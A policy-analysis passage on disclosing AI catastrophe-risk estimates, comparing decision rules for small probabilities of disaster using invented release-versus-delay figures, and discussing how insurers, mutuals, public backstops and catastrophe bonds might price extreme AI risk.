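The incentives against publishing numerical estimates are harder to fix. A developer that reported a 3% risk while its rivals reported a "low" risk would look like the most dangerous company in the industry, even if it was only more open than the others. It might also worry that a court would later hold the number against it. Developers are therefore unlikely to adopt a numerical format unless their rivals do too. Regulators could require every developer to use the same format, but the EU code lets each one choose,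 and those with high estimates have an incentive to use words instead of numbers.

The risk of misuse justifies withholding some details. A full attack-chain model shows which steps AI makes easier and which safeguards are weakest, and Anthropic redacted parts of its February report for that reason. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the disclosure above, because it gives results for whole families rather than individual steps. The developer could give the full models to outside reviewers under confidentiality. Developers may also be able to describe sensitive incidents in part. In its review of the August report, Claude criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about misalignment, and argued that the company could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

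## Decision rules for small probabilities of catastrophe

The same estimates can support opposite decisions, so disclosing them clearly doesn't settle what the developer should do. Suppose the developer can release its next system now or spend some months adding safeguards that cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by three-quarters in all three model families. The delay would cost the developer, its customers and the public $300 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. These figures are invented, and real catastrophes would not all cost the same.

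The table gives the expected loss over the first year of use. This loss is the probability of a catastrophe times $10 trillion, plus $300 billion if the developer waits.

| Model family | Release now | Release after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-chain | $1 billion | $300 billion |
| Incident-extrapolation | $10 billion | $303 billion |
| Loss-of-control | $1,000 billion | $550 billion |

Waiting is a bad bargain if either of the first two families is right and a good one if the loss-of-control model is right.

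### Five rules for one choice

The most familiar rule is to minimise expected loss. If $w_i$ is the weight on family $i$ and $L_i(a)$ is the expected loss of option $a$ in that family, the developer chooses the option with the lowest

$$E[L(a)] = \sum_i w_i\, L_i(a)$$

With equal weights, this is $337 billion for releasing now and $384 billion for waiting, so the developer would release now.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. If $q(u)$ is the loss that only a share $u$ of cases exceed, then

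$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\, du$$

If the developer releases now, the average chance of a catastrophe is 3.4%, so all of the worst 1% of cases are catastrophes and the expected shortfall is $10 trillion. If it waits to add safeguards, the average chance is 0.84%, so some of the worst 1% of cases involve only the cost of the delay. The expected shortfall drops to $8.7 trillion, so the developer would wait.

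A limit on an upper percentile requires a high estimate, not just a typical one, to stay below a fixed level. The 84th percentile of the three families' estimates is 10% a year now and would be 2.5% after safeguards. With a limit of 1%, the developer could not release the system even with the safeguards.

Worst-case choice dispenses with weights. The analyst keeps a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probabilities, finds the highest expected loss that each option could have, and picks the option for which that figure is lowest:

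$$\min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p[L(a)]$$

That is $1 trillion for releasing now and $550 billion for waiting, so the developer would wait.

Minimax regret also needs no weights, but it compares each option with the best one available in the same family:

$$\min_a \max_i \left[L_i(a) - \min_b L_i(b)\right]$$

Releasing now costs $450 billion more than waiting if the loss-of-control model is right, while waiting costs $299 billion more than releasing if the attack-chain model is right. A developer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore wait.

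| Rule | Release now | After safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $337 billion | $384 billion | Release now |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $10 trillion | $8.7 trillion | Wait |
| 84th percentile of at most 1% a year | 10% | 2.5% | Neither |
| Worst-case choice | $1 trillion | $550 billion | Wait |
| Minimax regret | $450 billion | $299 billion | Wait |

Whether the rules agree on waiting depends on the cost of delay. A developer minimising expected loss would wait only if the delay cost less than about $253 billion. The threshold is $375 billion under minimax regret, $750 billion under worst-case choice, and about $1.6 trillion under expected shortfall.

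All the rules have weaknesses. Expected loss depends on the weights, and here raising the weight on the loss-of-control model from 33% to 40% would reverse the decision. Expected shortfall depends on what share of cases counts as the worst. If the developer looked only at the worst 0.5%, all of them would be catastrophes with or without the safeguards, so safeguards that cut the risk by three quarters would appear worthless.

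Worst-case choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic model, however little anyone believes it. Under this rule, the developer would accept a delay costing $700 billion even though the safeguards are worth less than $10 billion in two of the three families. Minimax regret is less extreme because it also counts the cost of needless caution. But it measures regret against the other available options, so adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two even if nobody would choose it.

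Expected loss is the best starting point if the developer can defend its weights, since it uses all the estimates and all the losses. But the developer's weights are poor and the two options have similar expected losses, so it is reasonable to give some weight to minimax regret as well.

### Which statistic a threshold limits

A regulator could avoid some of these choices by setting a maximum risk, such as 1% a year, but would still have to specify which statistic must stay below that limit.

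| Statistic | Release now | After safeguards | Meets a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.025% | Both |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.22% | 0.05% | Both |
| Mean | 3.4% | 0.84% | Only after safeguards |
| 84th percentile | 10% | 2.5% | Neither |

The developer could truthfully say that its system's risk was a tenth of the limit, while a critic could truthfully say that it was ten times the limit. The decision also depends on how the mean is used. Releasing now minimises expected loss, but a 1% limit on the mean forbids release regardless of the losses from delay.

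"Percentile" is ambiguous too. The table uses a percentile of the models' probability estimates, but a regulator could limit a percentile of the loss. If the developer releases now, the 95th percentile of the loss is zero, because a catastrophe occurs in fewer than 5% of years, but the 99th percentile is $10 trillion.

In its 1986 policy on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specified that analysts should use mean estimates when comparing a plant's risk with the goals for deaths. Most proposed thresholds for AI aren't yet that specific. Jackson and colleagues describe them as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and give "meaningful uplift" as an example of wording too loose to enforce consistently. They see Bayesian-network models as one way to turn such wording into a probability.

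Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, recommend that companies define limits on risk but use them mainly to set limits on capability, which are easier to measure. This is sensible while risk estimates are so rough, but companies still need to specify which statistic they use, because a capability limit derived from the median would be much looser than one derived from the mean.

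The AI risk-modelling workshop suggested that enforcing a threshold may require upper-bound estimates. This is hard to do in practice because many current risk models in effect give lower bounds, which can show that a system's risk exceeds a threshold but not that it falls below one. If the attack-chain figure of 0.01% covers only known kinds of attack, it is no evidence that the total risk is below 1%.

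Using the highest estimate as the upper bound would let anyone block a release by adding a more pessimistic model. Using the 84th percentile has a different problem, because it can jump a hundredfold after a small change in the models' weights. A regulator could instead limit the mean estimate, which would not jump in this way, and set the limit well below the risk it considers intolerable. For example, it could set the limit at 0.1% if it wants to be confident of staying under 1%. The size of the margin would be a matter of judgement, but it would be visible.

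### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these rules assume that the loss has a finite mean, but some fitted curves, such as the power law for cyber incidents, have an infinite one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman derived an infinite expectation by a different argument and called the result the dismal theorem.

Let $c$ be future consumption as a share of today's. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and a common formula puts its value at $c^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. If $\eta$ is 2 and consumption falls to 10% of today's level, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as now. With $Y = \ln c$, the average value today of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is proportional to

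$$E\left[c^{-\eta}\right] = E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right]$$

If $Y$ follows a bell curve with a known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer is finite:

$$E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right] = e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2\sigma^2/2}$$

But nobody knows $\sigma$, so an analyst who estimates it from a limited record has to average over bell curves of many widths. Under standard assumptions, the result is a Student t-distribution, whose fatter tail makes the expected value infinite. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up everything it has today to secure slightly more consumption in the future. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the expected value finite.

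A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the t-distribution has three degrees of freedom, so doubling the distance into the far tail cuts the probability about eightfold. A fall in consumption to 1% of today's level is twice as far out on the logarithmic scale as a fall to 10%, so it is about an eighth as likely, but an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much. A fall to 0.01% is twice as far out again and again about an eighth as likely, but an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much. Worse outcomes therefore add more to the average, even though they are less likely.

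Weitzman attributed the result to "structural uncertainty", but his proof assumes the form of the curve and treats only its width as unknown, which is strictly parameter uncertainty. Doubt about the curve's form is a further source of uncertainty.

The theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough, consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) disputes how often these conditions hold. A society that valued consumption this way would pay any amount to remove an infinitesimal chance of zero consumption, and real societies don't behave like that. Nordhaus also argues that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

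*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2011) showed that the infinity disappears once the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit. A thin-tailed distribution can then even justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one, because it may give more probability to outcomes that are bad but not extreme.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally either. He made the result finite by setting a floor under consumption, which he tied to the value people place on the survival of civilisation. The result still grows without limit as that value rises, and nobody knows what the value should be. The theorem doesn't require unlimited spending, as his critics pointed out, but Weitzman was right that an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing where to cut off the tail of the distribution.

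The same problem arises with the power law that Henderson and colleagues fitted to victim counts. If losses followed this power law up to some maximum, each tenfold increase in the maximum would raise the expected loss by about 80%. Moving the maximum from $1 trillion to $100 trillion would more than triple the expected loss, even though the claims data would be the same. An analyst who uses such a curve should report the expected loss for several maximums.

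Nordhaus's point about changing course is weaker for a sudden loss of control than for climate change, which takes decades. It may still hold for a gradual loss of control, so the speed of the scenario matters as much as the shape of the tail.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

A finite expected loss can also produce strange decisions. Suppose someone proposes a fourth model, in which releasing the system makes human extinction certain and the safeguards reduce the chance to 25%. The developer thinks this model is almost certainly wrong and gives it a weight of one in a million. If each of 8 billion deaths counts as a loss of $10 million, extinction is a loss of $80,000 trillion. The fourth model then adds $80 billion to the expected loss of releasing now but only $20 billion to that of waiting.

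The totals become $417 billion and $404 billion, so the developer should now wait. Including a model that the developer considers almost certainly false has reversed the decision. A weight of one in ten million would not have reversed it, and nobody can reliably tell the two weights apart.

Counting future generations makes this worse. Nick Bostrom (2013) estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the Earth could support at least $10^{16}$ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, more than almost any other government action would save. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. A large enough promised reward makes handing over the wallet the better bet, however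 little Pascal believes the stranger.

One proposed limit is to ignore probabilities below a cutoff. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next day. This cutoff would remove the fourth model, but the result depends on how the analyst divides up the risk. Ten separate routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, would all fall below the cutoff, although their combined probability is about 1 in 2,000. An analyst who uses a cutoff should therefore apply it to the total. Even then, many developers could each stay below the cutoff while their combined risk exceeded it.

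Another limit is a cap on how much any outcome can count. With a cap of $100 trillion, the fourth model would add only $100 million to the expected loss of releasing now, which would not change the decision. But the cap treats extinction as no worse than the loss of about one year's world output. Beckstead and Thomas (2024) showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three drawbacks. It lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate, sometimes allows no increase in the stakes to make up for a slight drop in probability, or ranks options inconsistently, so that A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C.

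Holden Karnofsky (2011) proposed a more practical limit, based on evidence, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that people should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have believed without it, and adjust more when the estimate is rougher. A speculative model with very high stakes then has less influence than a well-tested one with modest stakes. This approach fits the developer's situation best because it doesn't require a fixed cutoff or a cap. But it relies on a prior belief about catastrophes, which is what the experts disagree about.

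The objection doesn't justify dismissing the original 3.4%, since homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely. It would apply if the loss-of-control model had a weight of one in a million, but anyone who thinks the weight should be that low has to argue for it from the evidence. Replacing expected loss with a worst-case rule wouldn't help either, because that rule ignores weights, so the fourth model alone would determine the decision.

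### How insurers price an uncertain tail

Insurers face the same decisions with their own money. They charge more than the expected claims, partly to pay for the capital they need in bad years. A simple version of the calculation adds a share $k$ of the standard deviation:

$$\text{premium} = E[L] + k \cdot \text{SD}(L)$$

The invented systems A and B both have an expected loss of $100 million a year, but the standard deviation is about $7.3 billion for A and $0.4 billion for B. If $k$ is 10%, full cover costs about $825 million for A and $138 million for B.

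Insurance regulators also have to choose a statistic. EU rules generally require insurers to hold enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in 200, the 99.5th percentile. That is $1 billion for both A and B. Switzerland instead uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which is about $9.1 billion for A and $1.9 billion for B.

Doubt about the probability raises prices further. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) found that underwriters wanted higher premiums when they were unsure of the probability or size of a loss. Suppose the developer wants $1 billion of cover against a catastrophe. The expected claim is $100,000 a year in the attack-chain model, $1 million in the incident model and $100 million in the loss-of-control model. An insurer worried about loss of control might ask for $100 million a year, while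 a developer that trusts the incident record would think $1 million was fair. They would not reach a deal, and an outsider could not tell from the lack of a policy which of them was right.

Even if a policy sold, its premium would reveal little about the worst outcomes. The insurer would pay at most $1 billion, so it would charge the same whether a catastrophe cost $10 trillion or $100 trillion.

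### The retreat from AI cover

Insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied to US states in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. State commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could remove a company's cover just by mentioning AI in a lawsuit. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

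Allen also describes an industry assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk outright. One problem is that customers know far more than insurers about their own use of AI. Another is the maximum possible loss, because one fault in a widely used AI system could cause thousands of claims at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. But if one fault triggers all the claims at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

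AI developers have little insurance compared with what a catastrophe could cost. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, which is 0.003% of the $10 trillion in the release example. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a much smaller and more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

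Anthropic's warning to investors is good evidence about the limits of insurance but weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, because companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk they can think of. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the language about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" appeared alongside the usual warnings. The insurance exclusions are also weak evidence about that probability, because insurers are responding largely to lawsuits over things like copyright and chatbot errors and would probably be withdrawing coverage even if a catastrophe were impossible.

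Some insurance scholars expect the gap to close. Allen cites Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that insurers already pay some claims under existing policies, and they expected a specialist market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. Their argument is convincing for ordinary losses. But cyber insurers had years of large breaches to learn from, and insurers can't learn to price a global catastrophe that way.

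### Mutual insurers and public backstops

Developers could insure each other against catastrophic risks that other policies exclude. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, argues that this could make developers more careful. A developer that can't pay for the full harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, and an insurer could correct this by inspecting its customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing the worst. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a legal requirement. The requirement would bar developers from using only a "captive", an insurer that the developer itself owns, since the money at risk would still be its own.

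In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) expects a mutual to enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. A law could also encourage mutuals indirectly. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make leading developers share liability for harm that one of them can't pay for, which would give each a reason to watch the others.

A mutual would have more reason than a captive to look for danger, but it would not spread the risk well, because several members could need payment at once if their systems share a flaw. Insurance can also make customers less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. According to Allen, two critics of cyber insurance found that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. A single mutual would face less pressure to compete this way, but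 the members who own it might prefer lenient inspections.

Governments could cover losses that exceed private funds. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, backed first by a shared industry pool and then by federal reinsurance. The US has used a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents since 1957. An industry report that Allen discusses suggests about $500 million of private cover for AI and a pool in the low tens of billions. With $30 billion in the pool, the two private layers would pay for about 0.3% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the public would bear nearly all the loss whether or not a formal scheme existed.

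The layers could still improve incentives for smaller disasters if developers pay first. A nuclear accident also happens at a known site, whereas a fault in an AI system could cause losses at thousands of companies. Allen therefore recommends that a law define in advance what counts as a catastrophic AI event. The government would need loss estimates to set the size of each layer, and Carpenter thinks it could collect them through something like the annual terrorism-insurance data call.

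AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest above the usual rate, and lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. The extra interest would give a public price for the risk, which the developer could compare with its own estimate. If investors demanded 6% a year for a bond that would lose everything in a catastrophe, that rate would fit a 3.4% risk plus a premium for uncertainty much better than it would fit a 10% risk. But the price would be least informative about the worst outcomes, because investors would have little reason to care about losing their money in a catastrophe they expected to destroy the financial system.
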